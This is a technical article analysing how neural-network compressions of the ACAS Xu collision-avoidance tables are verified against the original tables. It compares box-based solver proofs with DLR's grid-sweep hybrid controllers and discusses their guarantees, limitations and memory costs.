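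DeepPoly needed about 3 milliseconds per box. The exact solvers took roughly 200 to 270 times as long in total, although they ran only on the boxes DeepPoly left over. Nearly all the computing time therefore goes to the boxes with close costs.

The older design is the smallest of the three networks but took the solvers the longest, seven hours more than decreasing128, which has about twice as many parameters. A network that fits the table better may leave the solvers fewer narrow cases, which would offset the time added by its extra neurons.

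Fewer boxes fail than the agreement rates would suggest. Decreasing128 gives a different advisory from the table at 4.2% of all grid points, yet only 0.5% of its boxes fail. One reason is that the requirement is looser at borders, where a network can be wrong at one corner and still pass because its advisory matches another corner. The boxes also cover only one pair of speeds, while the agreement rate covers all speeds.

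### Scaling up to all speeds

The problem with varying speeds evidently has 36.784 million boxes. The paper writes this number as "36,784.10⁶", using a French decimal comma and a dot for multiplication, which an English reader could mistake for almost 37 billion. The grid confirms the smaller number. Each speed has 12 values in the table and therefore 11 intervals, and 304,000 × 11 × 11 is 36,784,000.

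If the average box took as long as before, all the times would grow by a factor of 121. DeepPoly would need 28 to 32 hours. Reluplex and Planet would need 242 days for regular50, 282 days for decreasing128 and 318 days for the older design.

The true times could be longer or shorter. A box with two more dimensions contains a wider range of encounters, so more neurons change sign and the bounds get looser. But it also has 32 corners instead of 8, which can mean more permitted advisories, making Property 1 easier to satisfy.

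Claire Pagetti of ONERA, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later presented results for both problems in *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023). *CertifAI* lists four networks and the number of boxes on which each satisfied Property 1. The third column below multiplies the time for the small problem by 121, for comparison with the time Pagetti reports for the large one.

| Network | Time, 304,000 boxes | Time × 121 | Reported time, 36.784 million boxes | Proved, small problem | Proved, large problem |
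|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex NN | 5 days | 605 days | Over a year | 84% | not given |
| Adversarial | 17 h | 86 days | 29 days | 94% | 93.4% |
| Corner | 32 h | 161 days | Over a month | 90% | not given |
| deellip | 26 min | 2.2 days | 3 days | 92% | 92.9% |

For the two networks with complete results, the simple multiplication was accurate to within a factor of three, overestimating the time for one and slightly underestimating it for the other. The scaled estimates of 8 to 10 months for the 2021 networks are therefore probably the right order of magnitude.

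The share of proved boxes also hardly changed between the two problems. If that held for decreasing128 too, about 200,000 of its boxes would fail at varying speeds. The networks in Pagetti's list would leave many more boxes unproved. The adversarial network has 2.43 million and deellip 2.61 million. Pagetti describes the ACAS Xu networks as having six layers of 50 neurons, the same as the 2021 design. Three of the four pass on 90% to 94% of the small problem's boxes, close to that design's 92%.

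It is unclear why the Reluplex network passes on only 84%. Pagetti may have tested the public prototype, while the 2021 team trained its own networks on the current table.

The most useful result is that deellip took 26 minutes to verify, while the adversarial network took 17 hours. Deellip's name matches that of a software library from DEEL, the research project behind the certification working group. The library trains networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the inputs change, which should keep the bounds tight. Deellip left about 7% more boxes unproved on the large problem, but that may be a good trade for engineers who want to compare many candidate networks, because each newly trained network needs its own proof.

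Engineers can also shorten long run times by dividing the boxes among many computers, because each box is a separate problem. A hundred times the computing power would cut a 318-day run to just over three days.

The 36.784 million boxes cover only the part of the table where τ = 0. Covering all ten values of τ would take about ten times as many. Boniol and colleagues found that τ has little influence on the advisory compared with the other inputs, so the difficult regions may be similar across values. But the networks for other values of τ have different weights, and a proof for one network doesn't carry over to another.

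### What newer verifiers would change

Verification tools have improved a lot since 2021. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, as a combination of linear bounds and branch and bound. It starts with bounds much like DeepPoly's. If these are inconclusive, it splits the input region or fixes the sign of a neuron, then computes new bounds for each part. This one program replaces both stages of the 2021 procedure and can run on a graphics processor.

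The same tool won again in 2026. If it took one second per difficult box, one machine would finish 2.5 million of them in 29 days. Processing many small boxes together on a graphics processor should cut that time considerably, so the months of solver time estimated from the 2021 experiment could fall to weeks or even days.

A faster verifier can also verify boxes that an older one left undecided. Boxes where the network really does return a forbidden advisory stay in the safety net until someone trains a better network.

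## Checking every table entry instead of every region

The solvers in the 2021 experiment took days because every box contains infinitely many possible encounters. The table has a finite number of entries, so a computer can run the network on each one. A team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) builds its hybrid controllers by comparing the network and the table at every grid point and storing the table's advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the controller rounds the encounter to the nearest grid point before it looks anything up. This method needs no solver, but its guarantee covers only the grid points.

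### The 2024 framework

Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, along with Advisory Viewer, a tool for inspecting networks by eye. It plots the networks' advisories over any two inputs and redraws them when the user changes another input. An engineer can spot a stray patch of wrong advisories this way, but would need a great many pictures to see the whole input space. To correct the errors, the team added a sparse lookup table, which stores only the points where a network is wrong.

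The team also defined a general file format so that engineers could build hybrid controllers for other tasks. A controller in this format consists of networks, tables and a manifest file, which lists the inputs, the values each input can take, and the network and table that apply to each part of the input space. In one of the team's examples, the range to the intruder runs from 0 to 100 feet in steps of 25 feet. One network and one table apply when the previous advisory is clear of conflict (COC) and τ is zero.

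A valid controller also has to follow a list of rules, which the team published in DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest*. Many of them are routine, such as the rule that every file named in the manifest must exist. Four of them decide which component answers:

- **Input coverage:** each network and table must accept at least the inputs that the manifest assigns to it.
- **Ensured responsibility:** every allowed input must have at least one network or table.
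- **Single responsibility:** no allowed input may have more than one network or more than one table.
- **Relayed responsibility:** the table must make clear, for any valid input, whether the controller should use a stored answer or run the network.

A gap in coverage would leave the controller without an advisory in some encounters. An overlap could give it different advisories from two networks for the same encounter. The last rule determines whether the controller uses the network or the table in each pair. With a sparse table, the controller runs the network whenever it finds no entry.

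These four rules cover how the parts fit together, so they would not reveal a missing correction. A table that had lost an entry would still satisfy all four, and the controller would use the network's wrong advisory at that point. Only a comparison with the original table can show that the corrections are complete. Checking the rules also requires a purpose-built program, because the standard method for checking the layout of such files can't compare one file with another.

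### Two open test systems

Some of the ACAS X systems were not publicly available in 2019, which made research on them hard to reproduce. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) therefore published two simplified systems, modelled on early prototypes, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS (VCAS) has nine advisories about climbing and descending, from "do not climb" to a strengthened climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute. Their tables come from the same kind of Markov decision process as the ACAS X tables, but a computer can solve each process in a few minutes.

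DLR's main study of the approach, published in August 2026 by Christensen and colleagues, uses both systems.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each network | Range, bearing, relative heading | Relative altitude, vertical rate of each aircraft, τ |
| Separate network for each | Previous advisory and value of τ | Previous advisory |
| Number of networks | 5 × 8 = 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
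| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |

In VCAS, τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, because the system itself takes care of the vertical kind.

The grid is finest where the aircraft are close. HCAS has range values every 25 feet up to 100 feet, but the last two are 48,000 and 56,000 feet. Bearing values are spaced 9 degrees apart, as are heading values.

The HCAS study covers only about a tenth of the original 2019 table. Julian and Kochenderfer computed that table for 81 values of τ, or 21.8 million states, but trained networks for only eight of those values. Christensen and colleagues used the same eight, which gave them 2.15 million points.

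### How the sweep works

For each grid point, a program runs the network, takes the advisory with the highest score and compares it with the table's. It stores the grid point and the table's advisory only if the two advisories differ. The network and the stored entries together then reproduce the table's advisory at every grid point.

Suppose an HCAS aircraft meets an intruder at a range of 8,200 feet, a bearing of 13 degrees and a relative heading of −100 degrees, with τ at 11 seconds and COC as the previous advisory. The nearest grid values are 9,000 feet, 9 degrees, −99 degrees and 10 seconds. The controller selects the network and table for COC and 10 seconds, then searches the table for the point (9,000, 9, −99). If the table has an entry for that point, the controller issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network on the same rounded values, for which the sweep has already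 verified the network's advisory.

The network therefore receives only inputs that the engineers have tested. In the 2021 design, the network receives the live values, so the team had to prove properties of whole boxes of inputs.

A sweep is also fast. On the workstation that Christensen and colleagues used, one VCAS decision took about 46 microseconds without the graphics processor. At that speed, checking all 36.5 million VCAS points one after another would take 28 minutes, and checking the HCAS points would take less than a minute. In 2021, the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours to check only the boxes, out of 304,000, that DeepPoly had left undecided. Those boxes came from the real ACAS Xu tables, so the comparison isn't on equal terms, but the difference in tables can't explain such a large gap.

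The sweep is fast because the program only has to calculate one output for each grid point. This takes the same time whether the costs are far apart or nearly equal, whereas close costs caused most of the solvers' work. The sweep also works for any type of network, while Reluplex relies on the two linear pieces of the ReLU function.

However, the sweep is stricter than Property 1 at borders between advisories, because Property 1 accepts the advisory of any corner of a box. Each grid point has only one correct advisory, so if the network shifts a border by even one grid step, the table needs new entries.

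Rounding errors, which can undermine a solver's proof, are also easier to handle with a sweep. Engineers can run the sweep with the same program that will fly, on the same type of computer, and any advisory changed by rounding will appear as a mismatch. A sweep on a workstation alone would not be enough, because the way a network is run can affect its advisories. The documentation for DLR's *pyCASX*, which runs HCAS and VCAS in a flight simulator, warns that two experimental ways of running the networks do not produce valid advisories.

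### Searching for a better network

Because a sweep costs so little, the DLR team could compare far more networks than the 2021 team. It varied four design choices:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU, LeakyReLU, GELU |
| Hidden layers | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| Neurons per hidden layer | 25, 50, 100, 150, 200 |
| Training target | All scores, or only the best advisory |

These options give 120 combinations. The team trained each one five times per network, because training starts from random weights and the results vary. The total for all 49 networks was 29,400 training runs. Each run lasted at most 10,000 passes through the data and stopped early if 1,000 passes brought no improvement. As in 2021, the team trained and tested on the complete table.

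For each design, the team measured the share of grid points that ended up in the backup lookup table. A lower share means a better network and a smaller table.

#### Activation functions

An activation function, such as ReLU, converts the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs, x, into the neuron's output. A ReLU neuron whose sum is always negative returns zero for every input and stops learning. LeakyReLU avoids this by multiplying negative sums by a small fixed number instead of replacing them with zero. GELU, which is common in large language models, is the smooth curve x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

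Earlier research on general tasks had favoured LeakyReLU, but ReLU left the smallest share of points to the table in both systems. It was also less sensitive to the number and size of the layers. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the best advisory being constant over large regions and changing abruptly at their borders. They argue that a ReLU network suits this pattern because many of its neurons output exactly zero for a given input. LeakyReLU keeps those neurons slightly active, which may add unnecessary corrections during training. A smooth function like GELU has no obvious advantage when the correct output changes abruptly.

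The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it separately. LeakyReLU bends sharply at the same place as ReLU, so sharp edges alone can't explain the difference between them. The result is still convenient for anyone who also wants to verify the network between grid points, since many verification tools were built for ReLU.

#### Depth and width

Christensen and colleagues found that networks with three or five hidden layers did best (they didn't test four). They suggest that shallower networks can't capture the complicated borders between advisories and that deeper ones are harder to train.

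Beyond 50 to 100 neurons per layer, the typical result hardly improved, but the five runs of each design differed more and more. The team interprets this to mean that a moderately wide network can already represent everything in the table. If that fully explained the plateau, the chosen networks should make no errors, but they still make some. The limit may instead be the training method, since a wider network can represent anything a narrower one can, and some of the wide networks did much better than others of the same shape.

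### Costs or advisories?

The clearest difference in the study was between regression and classification. With classification, the median number of points left to the table was at least ten times lower, and the reduction was largest in small networks. For classification, the DLR team used one-hot encoding, in which the target is one for the best advisory and zero for all others.

The 2021 team had found the opposite, but Christensen and colleagues think the two results are compatible. The earlier team tried classification only on decreasing256, a wide network with narrowing layers, designed for regression, whereas DLR used layers of equal width. Christensen and colleagues also point out that their training method for classification directly rewards giving the right advisory the highest score, which is all that matters when the system picks the highest-scoring advisory.

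Poor training is a more likely explanation for the classification network's 2021 results than a general weakness of classification. The network scored 76.06% over all ranges and 76.08% below 20,000 feet, so it must have scored about 76% above 20,000 feet. But COC makes up 95% of the table's advisories at ranges above 10,000 feet, so a program that always returned COC would have beaten the network at long range. The 2026 results are therefore the better guide to how the two methods compare.

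HCAS and VCAS use the scores only to pick the highest-scoring advisory, so Christensen and colleagues could discard the scores without changing any advisory on the grid. The full ACAS Xu needs every cost, for example to deal with several intruders. Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks on all the scores for this reason, although they too considered learning the advisory directly. A real system would need either regression networks, which made more errors in the DLR study, or another way to supply the costs, so these results don't settle which method ACAS Xu should use.

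### The final networks

The team chose ReLU and one-hot encoding for both systems, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons for HCAS and five for VCAS. It trained each network five times and kept the best run. Choosing the best run doesn't inflate the score here, because the score is an exact count over all grid points. In most machine learning projects, this choice does inflate the score, because the best run may have done well on the test sample by chance.

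| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Share left to the table | 0.35% | 2.23% |
| Points left to the table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |

The last row is calculated from the number of grid points. For HCAS, 0.35% of 2,151,680 is about 7,530, and for VCAS, 2.23% of 36,481,185 is about 813,500. That averages 188 stored points per HCAS network and 90,000 per VCAS network.

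Most of the computing time now goes into training, which takes an average of about two hours for each HCAS network and 30 hours for each VCAS network on a single workstation. Julian and Kochenderfer trained theirs in 15 and 30 minutes respectively, with smaller layers and 3,000 passes through the data. Their HCAS networks agreed with the table 97.9% of the time, so the new ones make a sixth as many errors. Their VCAS networks reached 94.9% but left out the intruder's vertical rate, so the new figure is harder to compare.

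#### Why VCAS needs the larger table

The final result for VCAS is surprising because VCAS had looked like the easier system. In the search for a better network, the median share of points left to the table was 10 to 100 times lower for VCAS than for HCAS. Christensen and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. A VCAS network sees about 75 times as many examples in each pass through the data, and it has no angles among its inputs. Angles cause trouble because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, but as inputs they are the two numbers farthest apart. The team proposes replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which are equal at both ends, but has not yet tried this.

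In the final systems the order is reversed, and VCAS leaves a share more than six times as large to the table. The most likely reason is that the search reported medians while the final figures are averages. A median doesn't depend on how bad the worst networks are, but an average does. If eight of the nine VCAS networks were wrong at only 0.1% of their points, the ninth could be wrong at 19% and the average would still be about 2.2%. Christensen and colleagues do mention that the VCAS networks differ considerably in difficulty.

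If this is right, the median was a poor criterion for choosing a VCAS design. The size of the safety net depends on the total number of errors, and a few bad networks may account for most of them. The team expects a separate design for each network to give a smaller system, with the greatest gains for VCAS.

The VCAS networks also have to fit many more grid points for their size. With the chosen layers, an HCAS network has 21,105 parameters (weights and offsets) for 53,792 grid points, or about 2.5 points per parameter. A VCAS network has 41,809 parameters for just over four million points, or 97 points per parameter. Wider layers did not help the typical VCAS network, but they might help the ones that make the most errors.

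### How far the test systems are from ACAS Xu

HCAS covers only a small part of what the ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, requires. Christensen and colleagues list the differences themselves:

| | HCAS | ACAS Xu standard |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Up to 56,000 ft | Up to about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Speed of each aircraft | Fixed at 200 ft/s | 0 to about 1,013 ft/s |
| Closing speed | About 400 ft/s | Up to about 2,025 ft/s |
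| τ | Eight values | Continuous |
| Advisories | COC and four turns | Turns towards a target direction, reversals, and combined horizontal and vertical advisories |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | About 1.2 billion |

The fixed speeds are the most serious limitation. Two aircraft closing at 2,025 feet per second would cross the entire HCAS range in 28 seconds, compared with at least 140 seconds at the speeds in HCAS. An advisory that leaves enough time at the HCAS speeds may come too late at the higher speed.

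VCAS is closer than HCAS to its full-scale counterpart, which for VCAS is ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft with pilots on board. VCAS covers vertical rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard, and has nine of roughly 14 advisories. The full grid would have an estimated 130 million points per network, about 32 times as many as VCAS. For HCAS, the factor is about 22,000.

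That factor probably overstates how hard it would be to apply the method to the existing ACAS Xu tables. The 1.2 billion points are an estimate for a grid that covers the full range of speeds and distances at spacings similar to those of the open-source tables. The ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues describe have a coarser grid, with about 9 million points (41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12) for each combination of τ and previous advisory, or 167 times the HCAS figure. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 144 speed combinations, since the ACAS Xu table has 62,361 points for any one pair of speeds, not many more than HCAS.

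A sweep over all five real tables would cover about 449 million points. At the speed measured for HCAS, 20 microseconds per decision, one processor would finish in two and a half hours. Larger networks would take longer, but still far less than the months of solver time estimated for the box method.

The number of points that would fail is harder to predict. If new networks matched the real tables as well as DLR's match HCAS, the safety net would need about 1.6 million entries. The decreasing128 network from 2021 disagreed with the real table at 4.2% of states, which would mean about 19 million entries if the rate held across all five tables. DLR's classification networks might do better, but Christensen and colleagues trained them only on the simplified systems, where each network learns only one pair of speeds.

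## What agreement with the table guarantees and what it leaves out

The 2021 team writes that its controller's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but Property 1 can't support a claim that strong, even if the solvers made no mistakes. Christensen and colleagues promise correct outputs at every point of the discretised input space, which follows directly from their exhaustive sweep. In flight, ACAS Xu also does more with its costs than pick the lowest one for a single known state.

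### Wrong advisories that Property 1 permits

Property 1 does not constrain where in a box the network returns each advisory. Suppose a box covers ranges from 8,000 to 9,000 feet, and the table gives strong left at the near end and clear of conflict (COC) at the far end. A network that returns COC throughout the box satisfies Property 1, and so does one that returns COC at 8,000 feet and strong left at 9,000 feet, even though both advisories are wrong.

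The network has this freedom only in mixed boxes, the 13% whose corners have different advisories. But these boxes lie along the borders between advisories, where networks tend to make mistakes.

The published figures suggest that the 2021 controller departs from the table at some grid points. The decreasing128 network gives a different advisory from the table at 4.19% of grid points across all speeds. If the rate is similar at the experiment's fixed speeds, about 13,700 of the roughly 328,000 grid points there would be mismatches. The safety net covers 1,664 boxes with eight corners each, so it includes at most 13,312 grid points, and far fewer if many boxes share corners. That would leave at least 400 mismatches, and probably thousands, outside the safety net.

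Property 1 does limit how far the controller can depart from the table. In any box where the network has passed, each advisory it returns matches the table's advisory at some corner of that box. The advisory is therefore one the table would give if each input changed by at most one grid step. That can still be a noticeable change. If the table's 39 bearing values are evenly spaced, one step is about 9.5 degrees, which at a range of 8,000 feet moves the intruder some 1,300 feet sideways.

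The 2021 team handles this by defining any corner's advisory as correct in a mixed box. This is reasonable where two advisories have about the same cost, as they usually do near their border, because swapping them then does little harm. The same reasoning doesn't apply where the costs jump, as the cost of COC does after a turn.

Engineers could catch the mismatches at grid points by adding a sweep of those points, which takes little computation. Exact agreement between grid points is harder because the network would have to switch advisories exactly where the table does. It almost never will, so nearly all the mixed boxes would end up in the safety net. The DLR design avoids this problem by rounding every encounter to a grid point before the network runs.

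### If the table interpolates

The corner check assumes that the table can only return advisories found at the corners of a box. This is true if the system rounds to the nearest grid point, but not if it interpolates between the costs stored at neighbouring grid points.

For example, a box with one input could have three advisories, A, B and C, with costs of 0, 4 and 10 at one end and 10, 4 and 0 at the other.

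| Position in the box | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Advisory with interpolation | Advisory with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one end) | 0 | 4 | 10 | A | A |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | A | A |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 | B | A |
| 0.5 (middle) | 5 | 4 | 5 | B | A or C |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 | B | C |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | C | C |
| 1 (other end) | 10 | 4 | 0 | C | C |

With interpolation, B has the lowest cost between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the box, although it doesn't have the lowest cost at either end. If A were a left turn, C a right turn and B "clear of conflict", an interpolating system would order no turn in that middle fifth, where a rounding system would order a left or right turn.

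The corner check permits only A and C, so it would then reject a network that copied the interpolated table perfectly. That error is harmless, because the safety net would take over in the box. But the check would also pass a network that returned A in the first half of the box and C in the second, even though this network would contradict the interpolated table across a fifth of the box. The controller would use it there without any warning.

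Boxes with the same advisory at every corner are safe under either rule. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the corner costs, with the same weights for every advisory, so an advisory with the lowest cost at every corner also has the lowest average. Interpolation could therefore undermine the 2021 proofs only in the 13% of boxes whose corners have different advisories.

#### Which rule ACAS Xu uses

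Christensen and colleagues write that the original table-based systems interpolate between grid points, and they cite Julian and colleagues for this. But Julian and colleagues describe "nearest-neighbor interpolation", which means rounding to the nearest grid point. The word "interpolation" may have caused the confusion.

That paper predates the standard of December 2020. Boniol and colleagues, whose institution ONERA holds a licence for the standard, cite it directly and also describe a lookup at the nearest grid point. The evidence favours rounding, which would make the 2021 corner check valid. A manufacturer would still want to confirm the rule in the authoritative text, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), which sets out the algorithms, because the proofs for mixed boxes depend on that rule.

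If ACAS Xu does round its inputs to grid points, the DLR method guarantees more than its developers claim. A table and a hybrid that round in the same way look up the same grid point for every encounter, so a hybrid built this way for ACAS Xu would return the table's advisory between grid points too, at least for a single encounter with known inputs. Christensen and colleagues limit their guarantee to the grid and describe their own rounding as a deliberate deviation from the original systems.

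### One pair of speeds

The 2021 team fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second (about 260 and 245 knots). They say these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", because advisories are similar when an aircraft flies slower.

This leaves out faster aircraft, although the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. For slower aircraft, the proof has to cover the network, and the claim about the table doesn't do that. Speed is one of the network's inputs, so even if the table gave identical advisories at 300 and 438 feet per second, the network could be right at one speed and wrong at the other.

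Flying slower can also make an encounter more dangerous. Boniol and colleagues proved that all five tables always give COC when the intruder is almost directly behind the ownship, on nearly the same heading, 8,500 to 62,000 feet away, and no faster than the ownship. At the 2021 speeds, the ownship pulls away from such an intruder at 24 feet per second. If the ownship slows to 300 feet per second, the intruder gains on it at 114 feet per second and closes a gap of 8,500 feet in 75 seconds. The property then no longer applies, and the fixed speeds are not the worst case for this encounter.

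It is also unclear what the controller should do at other speeds. It could pass the real speeds to the network, but the proofs don't cover those inputs. Or it could always use 438 and 414, so that the proofs apply, but then it would copy only one slice of the table. In either case, the safety net holds advisories for only one of the table's 144 pairs of speeds.

The 2021 team acknowledges that a complete safety net would have to cover every situation. Pagetti's later results cover all speeds but are for different networks, so they don't extend the 2021 proofs.

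### Proofs in exact arithmetic

Rounding on the aircraft's computer can undermine a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives an example of a robot that can only drive towards a wall. In exact arithmetic, a controller can always choose a speed that stops the robot in time. But once the robot is almost touching the wall, the slightest error in its speed causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still add up until the robot reaches the wall. The robot is safe only if it can also reverse.

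To address this, they first prove that the system stays safe as long as the network's output is wrong by no more than a fixed amount. A second program then works out how many bits each number needs to keep the rounding error below that limit.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to two VCAS networks, the ones that take over after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Allowing for errors raised the verification time from 19 to 27 minutes for one network and from 16 to 19 for the other. Both networks needed 42 bits per number if every number had the same length, whereas the 2021 team assumed 32 bits when calculating memory use. The 42 bits are a worst-case estimate for fixed-point arithmetic, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but 32 bits may not be enough.

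The result doesn't carry over directly to a hybrid controller, because Teuber and colleagues prove that the aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision, not that the network agrees with a table. They note that when a network chooses among a few fixed actions, even a tiny error changes the choice for some inputs near the border between two actions. This doesn't matter for their proof if both actions are safe. In a hybrid controller, the effect depends on the advisories at the box's corners. If the corners are weak left and strong left, Property 1 accepts either advisory anywhere in the box, so an accidental switch between them doesn't invalidate the proof. If every corner is COC, any other advisory is an error, and the proof needs a margin large enough to cover the rounding error.

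The 2021 team describes no such margin. Its check module also compares rounded numbers with the box edges, so it could place an encounter in the box next to the right one. Making each marked box slightly larger would solve this.

### Uncertain positions and several intruders

The comparisons so far between network and table assume one intruder whose position and speed are known exactly. ACAS Xu rarely has exact values, so it averages each advisory's scores over a weighted set of possible states.

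A network can match the table's advisory in every one of these states and still choose the wrong one overall. Here are made-up costs for two equally likely states:

| | Table: COC | Table: weak left | Network: COC | Network: weak left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| State 2 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 25 | 35 | 55 |

The network and the table both give COC the best score in state 1 and weak left the best score in state 2. When the scores are averaged over the two states, though, weak left scores best in the table and COC scores best in the network. Both states would pass Property 1 and the DLR sweep.

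Controllers that store only advisories, such as DLR's, have a bigger problem because they have no costs to average. Suppose COC has a 90% chance of a cost of 0 and a 10% chance of a cost of 1,000, while a turn has a cost of 5 in either case. The average cost of COC is 100, so a system that averages the table's costs chooses the turn. Choosing the advisory most likely to be best would instead give COC, with 90% probability, because this method doesn't account for how dangerous the unlikely case is.

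#### Evidence from simulation

Julian and colleagues found a related problem. Their networks' advisories matched the table's well, but in simulation the system reversed its advisories too often, in 4.4% of encounters. The problem involved adjustments, called online costs, that ACAS Xu applies to the stored values before it chooses an advisory. One of them penalizes COC and weak turns after a strong turn, so that the system doesn't end a strong alert too early. The networks ranked the advisories correctly, but the asymmetric penalty used in training had widened the gap between the best and the second best, and the adjustments were often too small to close it. Training the networks on the adjusted advisories removed most of the extra reversals.

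#### What a sufficient proof would need

A proof that covered all this would have to bound the error in the costs themselves. If every cost from the network is within ε of the table's, the weighted averages are too, and the network must choose the table's best advisory whenever its average cost in the table is more than 2ε below that of any other.

The lead that the best advisory needs can grow when there are several intruders. Julian and colleagues describe combining the costs either by considering only the worst intruder or by adding up the costs for all of them. With addition, the errors can add up too, so a guarantee for *n* intruders requires a lead of more than 2*n*ε. For 30 intruders and an ε of 10 on the table's scale of 0 to 15,000, the lead must be more than 600, and the costs are often closer than that at short range.

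The 2021 networks return all five costs, and the safety net stores them, so this controller could at least compute the averages. But Property 1 checks only which cost is lowest. Boniol and colleagues leave the costs out of their compressed tables. They state that their method can't handle encounters with several intruders and call adding the costs an open problem.

### Agreement is not separation

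Even a perfect copy of the table would not guarantee that aircraft stay apart. The table allowed some near mid-air collisions in simulation, and the copy would have the same flaws. To show that no collision can happen, engineers need a closed-loop analysis, which follows the aircraft as they move and repeatedly feeds their new positions back to the controller.

Clavière and colleagues analyzed the networks in this way without a safety net, assuming fixed speeds and an intruder that flies straight. In 12 days of computing, they proved that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart for 90.3% of the starting positions and headings, and left the rest undecided. Bak and Tran (2022) reached a harsher conclusion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS-Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*.

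Neither result shows whether a hybrid controller is safe. Its safety net would change some of the advisories in those encounters, and the outcome would depend on whether the table does better there. The table does not always do better. In one simulated encounter, Julian and colleagues' network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision that the table did not. They attribute such cases to the network's smooth output, which estimates values between grid points better than rounding does. A controller that agreed with the table everywhere would lose this advantage.

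The 2021 team answers that the table is part of an approved standard, so a manufacturer only has to show that the new controller does the same thing. The team also compared its design with the real table in simulated encounters. Relying on the table's approval is reasonable for certification, but it means the case for the controller's safety depends on evidence about the table.

Clavière and colleagues also suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state for which the networks have no safety proof. Because the switch would depend on proof that the aircraft stay apart, a harmless disagreement with the table would not trigger it. Using the table as the fallback would require proving that it is safe in the states where the networks' proof failed. Those states were most common when the intruder approached from the left or right, where Clavière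 and colleagues could prove safety for only about 75% of starting states.

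## Memory and speed compared with exact compression

A hybrid controller is more complicated than a table, so it is only worthwhile if it saves a lot of memory. The networks are tiny compared with the full tables, which take up 944 MB each and store five scores for every state, one for each advisory. The hybrid saves much less memory compared with a table that stores only the best advisory for each state.

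### The 2021 figures

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* gives the sizes of three hybrids. The last column here is recalculated at four bytes per parameter.

| Network | Parameters in all 45 networks | Networks, published | Failed boxes, published | Networks, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 598,725 | 102.6 MB | 564 kB | 2.4 MB |
| regular50 | 713,475 | 122.4 MB | 162 kB | 2.9 MB |
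| decreasing128 | 1,270,305 | 217.8 MB | 39 kB | 5.1 MB |

The published network sizes are too large by a factor of about 45. The parameter counts in the table already cover all 45 networks, and the team apparently multiplied by 45 again. The three sets take up 2.28, 2.72 and 4.84 MiB (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), truncated to two decimals. Multiplying these sizes by 45 gives exactly the published figures of 102.6, 122.4 and 217.8.

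Pagetti later gave the reduction as 4 GB to 3 MB, which is consistent with the recalculated sizes. Christensen and colleagues repeat the published sizes and attribute them partly to the 2021 team's "large regression networks". But a decreasing128 network has 28,229 parameters, fewer than the 41,809 in each of Christensen and colleagues' VCAS networks.

The paper also gives two conflicting sets of sizes for the failed boxes. The sizes in the table match the published box counts at 24 bytes per box, if a kilobyte is 1,024 bytes. The text also uses 24 bytes per box but gives 974 kB for the older design, 4.1 kB for regular50 and 4.0 kB for decreasing128. The 4.0 kB figure may have a misplaced decimal point, since decreasing128's 1,664 boxes take up 39.9 kB. The other two sizes would mean about 40,600 and 170 boxes, but the published counts are 24,057 and 6,912. There is no obvious way to reconcile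 these, so the sizes in the table are the ones to use.

Those sizes count only the 24 bytes for each box's six bounds, but the safety net must also store the table's costs at the box's corners. Each box has eight corners with five costs each, which adds 80 bytes at two bytes per cost. The safety net for decreasing128 would then grow from 40 kB to 173 kB, or somewhat less if neighbouring boxes shared their corners. The older design would need 2.5 MB, slightly more than its networks.

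The published totals also combine 45 networks, which cover every value of τ, with a safety net that covers only τ = 0 and one pair of speeds. A fairer comparison uses only the part of the table that the team verified, which has roughly 328,000 grid points and takes up 3.3 MB for their costs. Five decreasing128 networks and the safety net with its costs need about 0.74 MB, so the hybrid is between four and five times smaller.

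### The estimate of 65 MB

A safety net for all speeds is much larger. Boniol and colleagues report an estimate that the networks and safety net together need about 65 MB when one of the table's parameters is fixed. The estimate comes from Arthur Clavière's doctoral thesis on the hybrid controller, defended in July 2023. According to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023), Clavière developed a method and a tool for checking that a network-based controller correctly approximates another controller, and applied them to ACAS Xu.

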